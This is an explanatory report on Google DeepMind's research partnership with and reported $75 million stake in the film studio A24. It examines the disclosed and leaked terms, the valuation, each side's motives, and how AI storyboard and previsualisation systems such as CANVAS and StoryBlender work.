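# Google's $75 Million Investment in A24 and the DeepMind Filmmaking Partnership

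## What did Google and A24 agree to?

On 22 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and A24, an independent American film studio, announced a research partnership to develop AI tools for filmmakers. Google also bought shares in A24, for about $75 million according to press reports. Neither company has published the contract. Public information about it comes from a short post on Google's blog, remarks by people at the two companies, and news reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources. One of the most repeated terms, that Google gets no access to A24's existing films, appears in press reports but not in Google's announcement.

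### The two companies

A24 is a New York film producer and distributor, founded in 2012, that made its name with films that put the director's voice first. WIRED's *A24 Knows You’re Mad About the Google AI Collab* lists *The Witch*, *Moonlight*, *Midsommar* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* among its best-known titles, and Ari Aster, Celine Song and the Safdie brothers among the directors whose careers it has supported. Unusually for a studio, A24 has its own following. Cabili (2026), in *Google is investing $75 million in A24*, cites survey data supplied by A24 in which more than half of all moviegoers call themselves fans. The studio has recently taken on larger projects. Its horror film *Backrooms* passed $300 million at the global box office shortly before the Google deal, and it is preparing an adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring*, directed by Alex Garland, with a budget of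 around $175 million. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* mistakenly credits A24 with the recent hit *Obsession*, which Focus Features released.

Google DeepMind, which the entertainment business publication The Ankler calls Google's flagship AI lab, is run by Demis Hassabis, one of its founders. Its systems include Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Veo, which generates video and is the closest of the three to cinema. Veo is a form of generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns from existing examples and then produce new text, images, sound or video. DeepMind had already worked with individual directors, including Darren Aronofsky. Glamsham's *A24 Teams Up With Google DeepMind for Major AI Filmmaking Venture* describes the A24 deal as its first known partnership with an entire studio. Google did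 not name any product in its announcement, but Glamsham suggests, reasonably, that the deal could spread the use of Veo.

A24 Labs, the studio's technology group of about 20 people, handles A24's side of the work. Its leader is Scott Belsky, a partner in the studio who earlier cofounded Behance, a website where artists and designers show their work. WIRED calls Belsky a cofounder, apparently of A24 or A24 Labs, but Belsky did not cofound A24; he joined from the software company Adobe in 2025, thirteen years after the studio began.

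### How the news came out

Google and A24 began talking before Belsky left Adobe, according to Cabili's article for the business site Quartz, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The talks therefore lasted at least about six months, and well over a year if OraCore's *A24 and DeepMind put $75M into AI tools* is right that Belsky joined A24 in early 2025.

The Journal broke the story on Monday 22 June, and Google announced the deal the same day in a blog post by Eli Collins, a vice president of product at DeepMind. The post is three paragraphs long and includes a quotation from Hassabis. Collins described a research and development collaboration "spanning multiple projects over time", in which A24 and its filmmakers would help shape new technology and DeepMind would learn from their reactions. The post mentions the investment in one sentence, without giving the amount. DeepMind did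 not answer when Reuters asked about the amount, according to *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24* (Rooprai and Chmielewski, 2026).

*Google strikes AI partnership with A24* (Kay, 2026) reported that A24 would not comment that day on the partnership or the sum. Belsky had spoken to the Journal, but mainly about A24's wish to avoid prompted generation, where a user types a description and takes whatever image or video the model returns. Later that week, as fans complained loudly online, A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin sent WIRED a statement, which appeared on 26 June in *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash* (Gonzalez, 2026). Shin called the deal "a research partnership" and said A24 was working side by side with DeepMind's researchers. Her statement matches Google's account and adds no new terms.

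The $75 million figure comes from more than one leak. The Journal attributed it to people familiar with the matter. *Google invests $75 million in A24* (Lee) cited an unnamed source of the Los Angeles Times, and *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026) reported it as TheWrap's own information.

### The reported terms

| Term | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
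|---|---|---|
| Several research projects over time | Google | Company statement |
| DeepMind's researchers work beside A24's people | Google; Shin, in WIRED | Statements from both companies |
| Filmmakers give DeepMind feedback and guidance | Google | Company statement |
| Google invests in A24 | Google | Company statement, without a sum |
| The investment is about $75 million | The Wall Street Journal; Lee; Knapp | Unnamed sources |
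| The agreement is multiyear | The Wall Street Journal, through Cabili | Press report |
| The agreement is nonexclusive, leaving each side free to make similar agreements with others | The Wall Street Journal, through Cabili | Press report |
| A24 gets access to DeepMind's research, infrastructure and global reach | Kay; Rooprai and Chmielewski | Unnamed sources |
| Google gets no access to A24's content library (the finished films and series to which it holds rights) or its other content data | The Wall Street Journal, through Cabili | Press report |
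| The deal does not cover data training | Rooprai and Chmielewski; Lee | Unnamed sources |
| Filmmakers keep full creative control | Rooprai and Chmielewski | Unnamed source |

These articles may rely on fewer unnamed sources than they appear to. Kay and Rooprai and Chmielewski describe A24's benefits in the same words, including "global reach", and the sources for Lee's and Knapp's articles both made a point of saying that A24 was not raising capital. Most likely, one person, or a few people with the same notes, briefed several newsrooms on the same day. If so, these terms are a good guide to what the parties wanted the public to hear, but their appearance in four outlets does not count as four separate confirmations.

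The partnership is "multiyear", which rules out a one-off trial, but no report gives the number of years or a date on which either side may leave. Google wrote in its post that the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time". According to OraCore, Belsky also wrote on social media that the workflows (the order of tasks, people and software used to do a piece of film work) were still to be determined. On the public evidence, A24 and DeepMind agreed to work together for some years and left open what they would make. The contract may contain a schedule of projects, but nobody has reported one.

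The Next Web points out that the nonexclusive term leaves A24 free to use other companies' tools. It also leaves DeepMind free to sign with another studio. A nonexclusive agreement can still reserve a particular tool for one company, temporarily or permanently, but whether A24 has exclusive access to anything the partnership produces is not public.

Access to research would let A24's staff see and try models and techniques without waiting for a commercial release. "Infrastructure" presumably means the computing power and software needed to run large models, which a technology group of 20 people could hardly build for itself. "Global reach" is vaguer, but it may refer to distribution. Cabili and Knapp both describe the planned tools as serving distribution as well as production, a detail Google's post leaves out, and Kay writes of getting more stories "developed, produced and distributed".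 Distribution is half of A24's business, and a tool for it could do anything from automatic subtitling to planning a release, which is very different from helping a director prepare a scene. Neither company has explained what it has in mind.

In return, DeepMind gets the opinions of people who make films. Several articles go further than the announcement on this point. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and A24 team up on AI filmmaking research* describes A24's filmmakers testing tools in their day-to-day work, and The Next Web says DeepMind will get real-time feedback from working directors. Collins wrote only that the partnership would place DeepMind's innovations "directly within the creative process" and bring guidance from leading artists. Neither company's statements name a director as a participant. Shin's "we" most plainly referred to A24's own staff, and involving the directors who give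 the studio its reputation remains an aim. This matters for judging the deal because a studio technologist and a director with a film to finish would probably want different things from a tool.

The evidence for the terms on data and control is thinner than their prominence suggests. Most readers learned that the library was excluded from articles that restate the Journal's report, and the assurance that the deal involves no data training comes from anonymous sources. Accounts also differ on whether creative control stays with the filmmakers or the company. Rooprai and Chmielewski's source said that filmmakers would keep it, whereas Kay understood that A24 keeps "full creative control of its own growth".

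Google's $75 million went into A24 as a company. Collins described the collaboration first and then wrote that "in addition" Google had made an investment in A24. Other accounts tie the money to the joint work. OraCore reports that DeepMind is putting $75 million into the joint project, and the subheading of Knapp's article describes the investment as funding research into filmmaking tools. Part of the money may well pay for work at A24 Labs, but no published term requires that, and nobody has disclosed a research budget.

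### What remains undisclosed

Apart from the contract itself and its length, the most important undisclosed detail is who will own the tools. Google could build tools it owns into products for sale to any studio or the public, while A24 could keep tools it owns to itself or license them to others. The two companies could also share ownership. Hassabis's reference to building "new AI features" is slight evidence that Google will own them, since the phrase usually describes additions to an existing product. OraCore goes further, reporting that A24 has said Google's wider business will benefit from whatever the project produces and A24's own filmmakers will be able to use it. This is plausible but unconfirmed. OraCore gives no source and quotes no one at A24 saying it, and the claim appears in neither Google's post nor Shin's statement.

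The companies have not named any film that will use the tools. Reporters often mention *Backrooms* and *Elden Ring* as background on A24 and its rapid growth, not as part of the partnership. *Backrooms* was already in cinemas when the deal became public, and no report connects *Elden Ring* with DeepMind's technology.

There is no release date either. Google's post names no specific project, and the press coverage identifies only one, an early effort at A24 Labs, mentioned by Cabili, to generate storyboards, the drawings that show how a scene will be shot. The Decoder observed in June that the partnership had no concrete products or results. From July to early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a finished tool, a participating film or a change to the terms, so the account given in the last week of June is still the most recent. The lack of announcements is weak evidence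 of trouble, because the companies never set a public deadline and research of this kind can easily run for half a year without an announcement.

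## What did the $75 million buy, and what does each side gain?

Google received shares in A24 for its $75 million. Knapp reported that the payment was "tied to their AI deal and not a capital raise", which refers to the reason A24 sold the shares. In an ordinary capital raise, a company that wants money for its business finds a lead investor, agrees on a value for the whole company, and sells new shares at a price based on that value to everyone who joins the round. A24 did this in March 2022, when it sold $225 million of shares to a group led by the investment firm Stripes and planned to spend the money on its production and distribution business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Moonlight,’ ‘Euphoria’ studio A24 raises $225 million amid Hollywood deal frenzy* (2022). In June 2026, A24 sold shares to Google alone as part of a joint research agreement, and announced no round, share price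 or plan for the money.

The description of the deal as an investment in A24 suggests that the studio issued new shares to Google. If so, A24 received $75 million, and in that sense the deal did raise capital. The people who briefed reporters had a reason to avoid calling it a capital raise, because a studio that needs Google's money looks weaker than one that has picked Google as a research partner. The term would also be inaccurate if Google bought its shares from an existing owner, since A24 would then have received nothing, but no report describes such a sale.

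### How large is the stake?

Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm run by Josh Kushner, also invested about $75 million in A24, two years before Google did. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2024 that Thrive had supplied that sum as part of a $250 million round. The two investments are separate and the companies are unrelated, though the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Cabili, described Google's payment as comparable to Thrive's.

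The size of Thrive's contribution is less certain than A24's valuation at the time. Observations on film art (2024), a blog by film scholars, quotes a Variety report that A24 and Thrive did not disclose figures, but that sources put the valuation at about $3.5 billion. Axios (2024) gave the same valuation. Celluloid Junkie, a site about the cinema business, noted that Thrive was one of the top investors in OpenAI, so A24 has now taken money from a backer of OpenAI and from Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

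A24 has since raised another $400 million at a $5 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm XN, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Manfredi's *A24 Lands $5 Billion Valuation After Securing $400 Million Investment* (7 December 2026). Film-News.co.uk's *A24 lands $400 million cash injection ahead of Elden Ring gamble* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that the valuation excludes the new money, so A24 would be worth about $5.4 billion with it included.

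| Date | Investors | Amount | Reported value of A24 | New board member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Stripes and others | $225 million | $2.5 billion | Ken Fox of Stripes |
| June 2024 | Thrive and existing investors | $250 million, with $75 million from Thrive | $3.5 billion | Josh Kushner of Thrive |
| June 2026 | Google | About $75 million | Undisclosed | None reported |
| December 2026 | XN and existing investors | $400 million | $5 billion before the new money | Gaurav Kapadia of XN |

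On these figures A24 has taken in about $950 million from outside investors since 2022, and Google's $75 million is roughly 8% of it.

Dividing the payment by the value of the whole company gives the size of a stake. At $3.5 billion, $75 million buys about 2.1% of A24. At $5 billion it buys 1.5%. Both percentages are illustrations, because Google and A24 have disclosed neither the price nor the number of shares. The true price may well lie between the two, given that A24 had a record hit in cinemas by June 2026, but Google could also have negotiated a discount in exchange for its technology, or paid extra for the partnership. In 2022 outsiders had more to work with. A24 said then that its new investors would hold less than 10% of the company for their $225 million, and TheWrap's *What A24’s Whopping $2.5 Billion Valuation Says About the Indie Darling* used that statement to arrive at $2.5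 billion. (Exactly 10% would have implied $2.25 billion; $2.5 billion corresponds to 9%.)

The December round has probably changed Google's position already. If A24 issued $400 million of new shares on top of a $5 billion valuation and Google bought none, a 2.1% stake would have fallen to about 2.0%, and a 1.5% stake to about 1.4%. The shares may still have gained value. If Google paid the 2024 price, its $75 million stake would be worth about $107 million at the December valuation. Google may also have bought more shares, since Manfredi reports that existing investors joined the round but does not name them.

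A holding of one or two percent would give Google almost no voting power if its shares carry ordinary votes, but even small shareholders can negotiate other rights. Thrive's investment in A24 got Kushner a board seat, according to Celluloid Junkie, and Thrive paid about as much as Google did if The Information's figure is right. Investors sometimes also get the right to see internal accounts, or to match a rival's offer if the company comes up for sale. A right to match offers could be important at A24, which explored a sale in 2021, according to The Information. No one has reported whether Google has a board seat or any special rights.

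### Did A24 need the money?

An obvious objection to the deal is that A24, with a hit like *Backrooms*, had no need to sell part of itself to Google. The studio didn't appear short of cash in June. By then *Backrooms* had passed $300 million in ticket sales, and it had cost only $10 million to make, according to SlashFilm's *Backrooms Did Something No Other A24 Movie Has Done*. A24's previous record was $191 million, for *Marty Supreme*, which cost seven times as much to make. By mid-November *Backrooms* had reached $400.1 million, with $197.5 million from the domestic market and $202.6 million from the rest of the world, according to The Numbers' *Backrooms (2026)*.

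Studios receive much less than audiences pay at the box office, though. Cinemas typically keep around half. The distributor must then recover its marketing costs, and The Numbers lists three production and financing companies on the film besides A24, which presumably each take a share of the profit. Success also makes the next film more expensive. The Express Tribune's *A24 reportedly offers Kane Parsons $20 million deal for future projects* (2026) describes an agreement with the director of *Backrooms* worth twice the film's budget.

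The rest of A24's year was weaker. On the day of the Google announcement, a columnist at Showbiz411 (2026) called *Backrooms* a fluke and counted eight disappointing A24 releases since January, including *The Death of Robin Hood*, which made $2.6 million that weekend. The columnist plainly dislikes much of what A24 makes, and a cheap film can recover its costs without a large audience. Still, a studio that releases many small films depends on occasional large successes that it cannot plan.

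A24's plans are also getting more expensive. By December, Film-News.co.uk put the budget of *Elden Ring* at $200 million, up from the $175 million reported in June, and gave a release date of March 2028. The new budget is up to twenty times the cost of *Backrooms*, and A24 must find most of the money long before the film's release. Google's payment would cover about two-fifths of the budget, though nobody has linked the two.

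In December, after *Backrooms* had earned $400 million in cinemas, A24 raised $400 million from XN and its existing investors. That was more than five times Google's sum, and no technology partnership was reported as part of the deal. A24 clearly had uses for outside money, but it could probably have found $75 million elsewhere. Talks with Google also began long before *Backrooms* opened on 29 May 2026, so neither the film's success nor the cost of following it up can have started them. Unlike an investment firm, Google could offer access to DeepMind's researchers and computing power.

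A24 presents the deal as a way to gain influence. Its spokesperson told WIRED, "we want to dictate what tools get built for artists", in a statement quoted in No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind*. Cabili quotes Belsky on uses of AI that "preserve creative control and support risk-taking". *Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire* (Dotan, 2026) cites people close to the studio who said that artists had pushed for the tools and that management had not imposed them for business reasons. This may be true, but the sources had good reason to say it during a week of bad publicity, and no artist has publicly confirmed it.

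A24 denies that cutting costs is its motive. Belsky told the Journal that most AI developers make the mistake of selling their products as a way to make films cheaper and faster instead of better, according to The Next Web. But better planning and lower costs are hard to separate for a studio moving from $10 million films to $200 million ones. A tool that prevented a badly planned day of shooting would also save money, and far more of it on a large production than on a small one.

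### Google's motives

Google says it formed the partnership to get expert feedback. Hassabis said in the announcement that the best way to develop tools for artists was to work with them directly, and Collins spoke of putting technology into the hands of "the best minds in the field". This is sensible. Ordinary testers can judge whether a generated image is sharp or matches its description, but it takes a filmmaker to notice that two characters in consecutive shots would not appear to be looking at each other, or that a planned camera position leaves no room for the lights. But feedback alone does not explain why Google bought shares. It could have hired directors as consultants, and it had already worked with several without owning part of a studio.

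Commentators have proposed two further motives, which neither company has stated. One is to get directors using Google's tools early in their careers. No Film School argues that directors who learn Google's video models at A24 will keep using them as they move to larger productions. Their collaborators would then have to work with the same tools, and makers of editing and effects software would be under pressure to support them. A small number of directors could therefore help make Google's product an industry standard. Google's support for film schools fits this theory. Erik Barmack, a columnist for The Ankler, has written about why Google and similar companies pay for AI courses at leading schools. However, the agreement with A24 is nonexclusive and its directors can use whatever they like, so they will keep using Google's tools only if the tools turn out to be good.

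The other proposed motive is reputation. Barmack's *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool* argues that Google is "borrowing A24's cultural credibility" to make its plans for AI seem cooler, safer and more inevitable. Barmack says that Google's products are everywhere but hardly anyone feels attached to them, while A24's logo can interest people in a film they know nothing about. The fan survey that A24 supplied and Google's choice of partner both give this argument some support. If Google had wanted only technical advice, it could have gone to a visual effects house or a larger studio with more productions to test on, but neither would have brought A24's following among young directors and audiences.

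Barmack's argument is an inference about intentions. A simpler explanation also fits the facts: DeepMind may have wanted demanding filmmakers, and A24 works with many of them. Both motives could have played a part, since tools that A24's directors liked would be better publicity for Google than any announcement. If reputation was the main goal, the first results were poor, because the news made many fans angry with A24 and did little visible good for Google.

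The price does not help much in choosing between these explanations, because Google could afford to pay it for almost any reason. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Google's parent company put $51.4 billion into capital spending, mainly on data centres and equipment, between July and September 2026. At that rate, Alphabet spends $75 million about every three and a quarter hours. In June, The Next Web compared the A24 investment with an earlier plan for $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending in 2026. The investment is about 0.04% of even the lower figure. Buying shares is not capital spending, so Google's other investments may be a fairer measure. Cabili mentions a commitment of up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. That is more than 500 times the investment in A24.

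Google's money bought shares that it might one day sell, possibly at a profit. A24 has risked its reputation, which is harder to value or recover. The financial risks are uneven, but the subheading of Barmack's column goes too far in claiming that the risks "fall entirely on one side", meaning A24's. Damage to A24's name would also reduce the value of Google's shares and the credibility that Google supposedly came for. So far investors do not seem to see much damage. Less than six months after the backlash, XN accepted a valuation of $5 billion, and Kapadia, in explaining the decision, called A24 "a generational brand".

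## What tools are being built, and how would an AI storyboard work?

The storyboard application at A24 Labs is still the only tool reporters have identified. A24 has not shown it in use, published its design or named the models behind it. Published research shows how such an application could work, and can be used to test Belsky's claim that A24's tools will look nothing like prompted generation.

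### A24 Labs

Scott Belsky founded A24 Labs, according to the biography on his website, which is probably why WIRED used the word "cofounder". He ran Behance until Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, bought it in 2012, and was later Adobe's chief product officer and chief strategy officer. The launches the biography lists from those years include Adobe's AI models and content credentials, an open standard for recording how someone made an image. Belsky therefore came to A24 with experience adding AI to software that professional artists already used.

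Scott Belsky's author page on Adobe's blog dates his departure to March 2025. The talks with Google reportedly began before then, so they lasted nearly fifteen months or longer.

The New Yorker gave the first public description of A24 Labs later in 2025. According to the summary in The Daily Dot's *A24 needs to check themselves before they wreck themselves*, Belsky was hiring engineers and designers, partly to build internal tools for predictive marketing and "audience discovery" (finding people who might want to see a film). This may be why some reports in June 2026 said the planned tools would serve distribution as well as production. For filmmakers, Belsky suggested debating a character's psychology with a large language model and "pre-visualizing characters, costumes, and particular scenes" before shooting. The storyboard application fits the pre-visualization idea, which A24 had made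 public months before announcing anything with Google.

Nobody has reported that A24's application will find production problems automatically. TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood* describes storyboards as sketches used to visualise scenes and "identify logistical issues" before production, but that phrase applies to storyboards in general, including pencil drawings in which a director can spot such problems.

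### What storyboards and previsualisation do

A storyboard shows the crew what the director has in mind while changes are still cheap. A script might specify only that a woman learns her brother has sold a boat. The director could film this in one wide shot or in a series of close-ups, and each choice changes the crew's work. If the camera only faces one end of a room, the art department can leave the other end bare. Creative Bloq's *Hollywood has a creativity problem* makes the basic point that a shot remains open to interpretation until everyone can see it.

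Drawings convey composition better than they convey light or texture. In *Picturing the imaginary*, chapter41 points out that directors have traditionally explained the look of a film in words. AI images could show it directly if the software gave enough control over framing, lighting and lenses.

Previsualisation adds movement and, when artists do it in 3D, real measurements. Adam Holmes, who leads a team of more than 60 layout artists at Sony Pictures Imageworks, describes the process in *Creative Freedom vs. Production Reality* (2026), an interview published by the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH. For the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*, the team adapted a video game engine so that artists could walk a character through unfinished sets and test compositions with the production's lenses. They sometimes found that a couch was too big or a door frame too small. Such mistakes take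 little work to fix in a rough model, but fixing them in a finished set means sending work back through several departments.

Holmes also warns that exploring an idea and preparing a production require different tools. Pictures for a pitch can be messy, but other departments build from production pictures, so those need to have the right scale. This matters for AI storyboards because an image model can draw a beautiful view from a spot where no camera would fit.

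### From a script to a set of panels

The process described here is a generic one, which combines steps from published systems. A24's may differ at every point.

In an invented scene, Ruth walks along a beach at dusk to her late father's boat shed. Her brother Dennis is inside, with a blue mug beside him on the workbench. Dennis admits he sold their father's boat. Ruth knocks the mug to the floor, breaking it, and walks out. The producer has set aside one day and one evening for the scene.

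A language model first splits the script into scenes, and each scene into shots, with a suggested framing, lens and action for every shot. A 24 mm lens takes in a wide view, while an 85 mm lens takes in a narrow one and suits faces. The director then changes whatever seems wrong. For Ruth's scene the result might be this:

| Shot | Action | Framing and lens | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth walks towards the shed | Wide, 24 mm | Beach, dusk |
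| 2 | Ruth opens the door and sees Dennis | Medium, 35 mm | Shed |
| 3 | Dennis says that the boat is gone | Close-up, 85 mm | Shed |
| 4 | Ruth listens | Close-up, 85 mm | Shed |
| 5 | Ruth's hand knocks the mug off the bench and it breaks | Close-up, 50 mm | Shed |
| 6 | Ruth and Dennis stand over the pieces | Wide, 24 mm | Shed |
| 7 | Ruth walks away | Wide, 24 mm, from the far side of the shed | Beach, dusk |

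The software also needs to track what stays the same and what changes. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song et al., 2026), a storyboard system from the University of Maryland and Google, uses a language model to plan this before any drawing begins. For every shot, the plan lists each character's appearance, the location and the state of each important object. For example, the mug is "whole" in shot 4 and "broken" in shot 6. The plan also accounts for later shots. Because Ruth must be able to reach the mug in shot 5, the bench has to stand near the door in shot 2.

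An image model then draws the panels. Most earlier storyboard generators use diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a picture. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to solid static. They give the model a noisy picture with its caption, and the model estimates which part is noise. The engineers measure the error, adjust the model slightly to reduce it, and repeat the process across all the noise levels.

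To make a new picture, the software starts with random noise. The model estimates the noise and the software removes some of it, often repeating this for a few dozen steps. Large shapes usually appear before details. The user's description influences every estimate, so "a woman at the door of a boat shed" steers the picture towards shapes that accompanied similar words in the training data. Commercial models may combine diffusion with other techniques.

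However, a text description leaves most of a picture unspecified. Thousands of different women could fit the words "a woman in a green coat", and each new panel starts from new noise, so seven separate prompts would probably show Ruth as seven different women. To narrow the choice, the director can give the model a photograph of the actor, a picture of the set and a rough sketch of the composition along with the text.

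The order in which shots are drawn also matters. According to *GroundShot* (2026), viewers judge consistency by comparing each later view of a person or place with the first clear one. The paper presents software that draws the most useful reference shots first, regardless of story order. In shot 1, Ruth is a small figure on a beach, so the panel would show almost no detail of her face. It makes more sense to draw shot 2 first and use it as a reference for the distant figure.

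The panels can still contain mistakes. The first version of shot 6 might show the blue mug whole on the bench, because the model used shot 2 as its reference for the room and copied the mug too. To catch such errors, CANVAS draws several versions of each panel, and a second model answers questions about them based on the plan, such as whether the mug is broken. The software keeps the highest-scoring version and stores an updated picture of the room for later shots. Mondal and colleagues found little further improvement beyond three versions.

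A video model can turn the approved panels into rough moving shots. It takes a panel as the first frame and generates the frames that follow, perhaps with an instruction to move slowly towards Dennis. *Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out that this two-stage method only ensures that the shots' opening frames match one another. If Ruth turns round during shot 4, the video model must generate the back of her coat without a reference, and it may generate a different one for shot 7.

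The final step is to check the shot list against practical limits, and ordinary software could do most of this. Suppose the beach has 30 minutes of usable dusk light. Shots 1 and 7 take 10 minutes each to film, and moving the camera to the far side of the shed takes another 30. That adds up to 50 minutes, so the crew cannot get both shots in one evening. The director could ask for a second evening, or film shot 7 from the same position as shot 1 with a longer lens. Changing the lens might take 5 minutes, for a total of 25. The five interior shots could move to the afternoon if the crew covered the windows.

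Someone has to enter the length of dusk and the time needed to move the camera for the check to work, because no image contains these figures. An experienced assistant director may well see the problem without software. The benefit would be greater on a production with hundreds of shots, where one late change can affect many others. Tech.eu's *When Hollywood feared AI, Filmustage bet on pre-production instead* (2026) reports that more than 34,000 students and independent filmmakers already use AI planning tools from one company, Filmustage.

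### How well can current systems keep shots consistent?

AI-generated sequences still often lack consistency from shot to shot. *CineEvolve* (2026) compares a new system for multi-shot video with six existing ones. It gives examples of clothes that change colour between shots, distorted faces and a missing establishing shot, the wide view that shows the audience where a scene takes place.

Mondal and colleagues tested whether planning and stored reference pictures help. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image for the drawing and compared CANVAS with four alternatives. The strongest was the same image model, supplied with only the previous panel and a picture of each character. One set of test stories was deliberately hard, with places that return after long gaps and characters who change clothes. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the results out of five:

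| Consistency of | Gemini with the previous panel | CANVAS |
|---|---|---|
| Background in consecutive shots | 4.48 | 4.88 |
| Background when a place returns later | 3.83 | 4.88 |
| Objects | 4.06 | 4.19 |
| Characters | 4.39 | 4.91 |

The biggest improvement came when a story returned to an earlier place, which makes sense because the previous panel shows a different place. Objects improved least, so errors like the unbroken mug may be among the hardest to remove.

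The researchers then tested CANVAS on a sample of 20 stories, switching off one part at a time. Without a fixed reference picture for each character, the average character score fell from 4.24 to 2.59. Without the stored backgrounds, the score for places that reappear fell from 4.73 to 2.44. These drops suggest that pictures keep a sequence consistent much better than words do.

The scores should be read with some caution because the set of hard stories was small and came from another AI model, GPT-5.2. A Google model also graded pictures made by a Google model, although the researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. When fifteen people compared scenes side by side, they preferred CANVAS to its strongest rival 68.3% of the time, which is a clear preference but a much smaller lead than the table might suggest. The study did not test whether a crew could plan a day's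 filming from the panels.

*StoryBlender* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the consistency problem by building each scene in 3D. Language models turn the script into instructions for Blender, a 3D graphics program, which places the characters and furniture in a virtual set and points a camera at them. Every shot shows the same set, so a bench cannot change shape between panels.

The researchers tested StoryBlender on 178 shots from eight feature films, including *The Godfather* and *Pulp Fiction*. Its characters scored 0.917 for similarity across shots, where 1 means identical. Characters from Qwen-Edit, a system that works on flat images, scored 0.849. Qwen-Edit was much better at showing what the script described. For actions, it scored 3.613 out of 4 while StoryBlender scored 2.629, perhaps partly because StoryBlender takes its characters' movements from an existing animation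 library. People who ranked all seven systems still liked StoryBlender best, with an average rank of 1.84 against 2.23 for Qwen-Edit.

A 3D set also makes some practical checks more reliable. When the language model received Blender's data on collisions and other geometric faults, the error score for the direction of objects fell from 0.377 to 0.012 in three rounds. When it revised its layouts without that data, the score was still 0.129 after five rounds. This is a good argument for measuring the scene in 3D if a storyboard tool is meant to reveal production problems. A flat picture can easily get distances wrong, such as the space for a camera between Dennis and the wall.

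### DeepMind's current models

Google DeepMind has models for each kind of image in this process, though neither company has said which ones A24 Labs uses. DeepMind's Nano Banana can create and edit still images. CANVAS uses a version of it called Gemini 3 Pro Image, and StoryBlender uses Nano Banana to draw objects missing from its 3D libraries.

DeepMind has two families of video models, Veo and Gemini Omni. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page calls Veo its leading video generation model, but the newest release is a Gemini Omni model. Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* on 5 November that the latest version can generate and edit clips of up to 15 seconds, at a 30% lower price. Fifteen seconds is long enough for any of the seven shots in Ruth's scene. Oberoi (2026) adds in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the model follows reference pictures more closely and lets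 users revise a clip with successive instructions. Both changes would help with previsualisation, where a director usually wants to correct a shot without losing the parts that already work.

Genie 4 is DeepMind's current world model, a system that generates a place the user can move around in. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced it on 27 October with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. A director could explore a generated boat shed in real time before choosing where to put the camera, much as Holmes's artists explored their unfinished sets. Holmes's artists, however, worked with the models the production was going to use. A generated shed might not match the real building, so the director would still need to check its dimensions before relying on it.

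### How different would this be from prompted generation?

Belsky told the Wall Street Journal that the new tools "won't look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. Futurism, a technology news site, was sceptical, pointing out that A24 Labs was already working on AI-generated storyboards. Belsky's distinction predates the deal. *Creativity vs Control* (Belsky and Kirwin, 2025), a February 2025 podcast, covered a move from a "prompt era" of AI to a "controls era".

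The claim would be true of how a director works if the tool had the right controls. The director would need to sketch a composition and get a panel that follows it, choose the exact lens and camera position, keep an approved face or set fixed and, above all, change one thing without altering the rest. StoryBlender can already make such isolated changes. An instruction to switch to a close-up moves only the virtual camera, and the user can also open the 3D file and move the camera by hand. A typical image generator responds to the same request with a new picture, in which the mug may have changed colour.

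Holmes, who has no connection with the A24 deal, makes a similar distinction. Holmes compares generating repeatedly to pulling the handle of a slot machine, and says it can be useful early on for finding out what doesn't work but is a poor way to get a shot approved. For approval, Holmes wants the artist's idea on the screen with all the data still editable.

Belsky's description requires more than better consistency. CANVAS keeps faces and rooms stable, but its software chooses among the versions of each panel, and its developers leave user feedback for future work. A director who typed in a scene and received seven perfectly matched panels would still be doing prompted generation. Control is also harder in video. In October 2026, *Mise-en-Video* observed that many models that generate several connected shots accept only text guidance, and proposed 3D controls.

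Even with all these controls, a generative model would probably still make the pictures. If the director sketches shot 6 and sets the lens, the model fills in the expressions, the folds of the coats and the light on the floor, using patterns from its training data. The tool may also still use prompts, since a language model can write them from the shot list without the director seeing them. StoryBlender generates objects missing from its libraries. A24 could avoid most of this by building a tool that only arranges ready-made 3D figures, but reporters would hardly have called the result AI-generated storyboards.

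Belsky's claim is therefore plausible for the controls but doubtful for the underlying technology. People object to prompted generation for different reasons. Good controls would help a director who dislikes accepting whatever the model returns, but not someone who draws storyboards for a living or who objects to how companies obtained the training data. Belsky also said the tools' workflows were still to be determined.

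## What had Google already done in filmmaking?

By June 2026, Google had worked on a live-action short, an animated short, a web series about the American Revolution and a giant-screen version of *The Wizard of Oz*. While making the two shorts, DeepMind's researchers found that text prompts gave directors too little control and built other ways to steer the models. This somewhat supports Belsky's description of the A24 tools. But all four projects put generated images on the screen, whereas A24's storyboard application is for planning.

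### The partnership with Darren Aronofsky

Darren Aronofsky, who directed *Black Swan* and *The Whale*, founded Primordial Soup to make films with AI. The company announced its partnership with DeepMind in May 2025, at Google's annual developer conference. IT Brief New Zealand's *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate* (2026) describes a plan for three short films, each by an emerging director. Aronofsky would mentor the directors, DeepMind's research team would help with production, and the directors would get early access to Veo. Two of the three directors had not yet been named when The Washington Times (2025) covered the deal.

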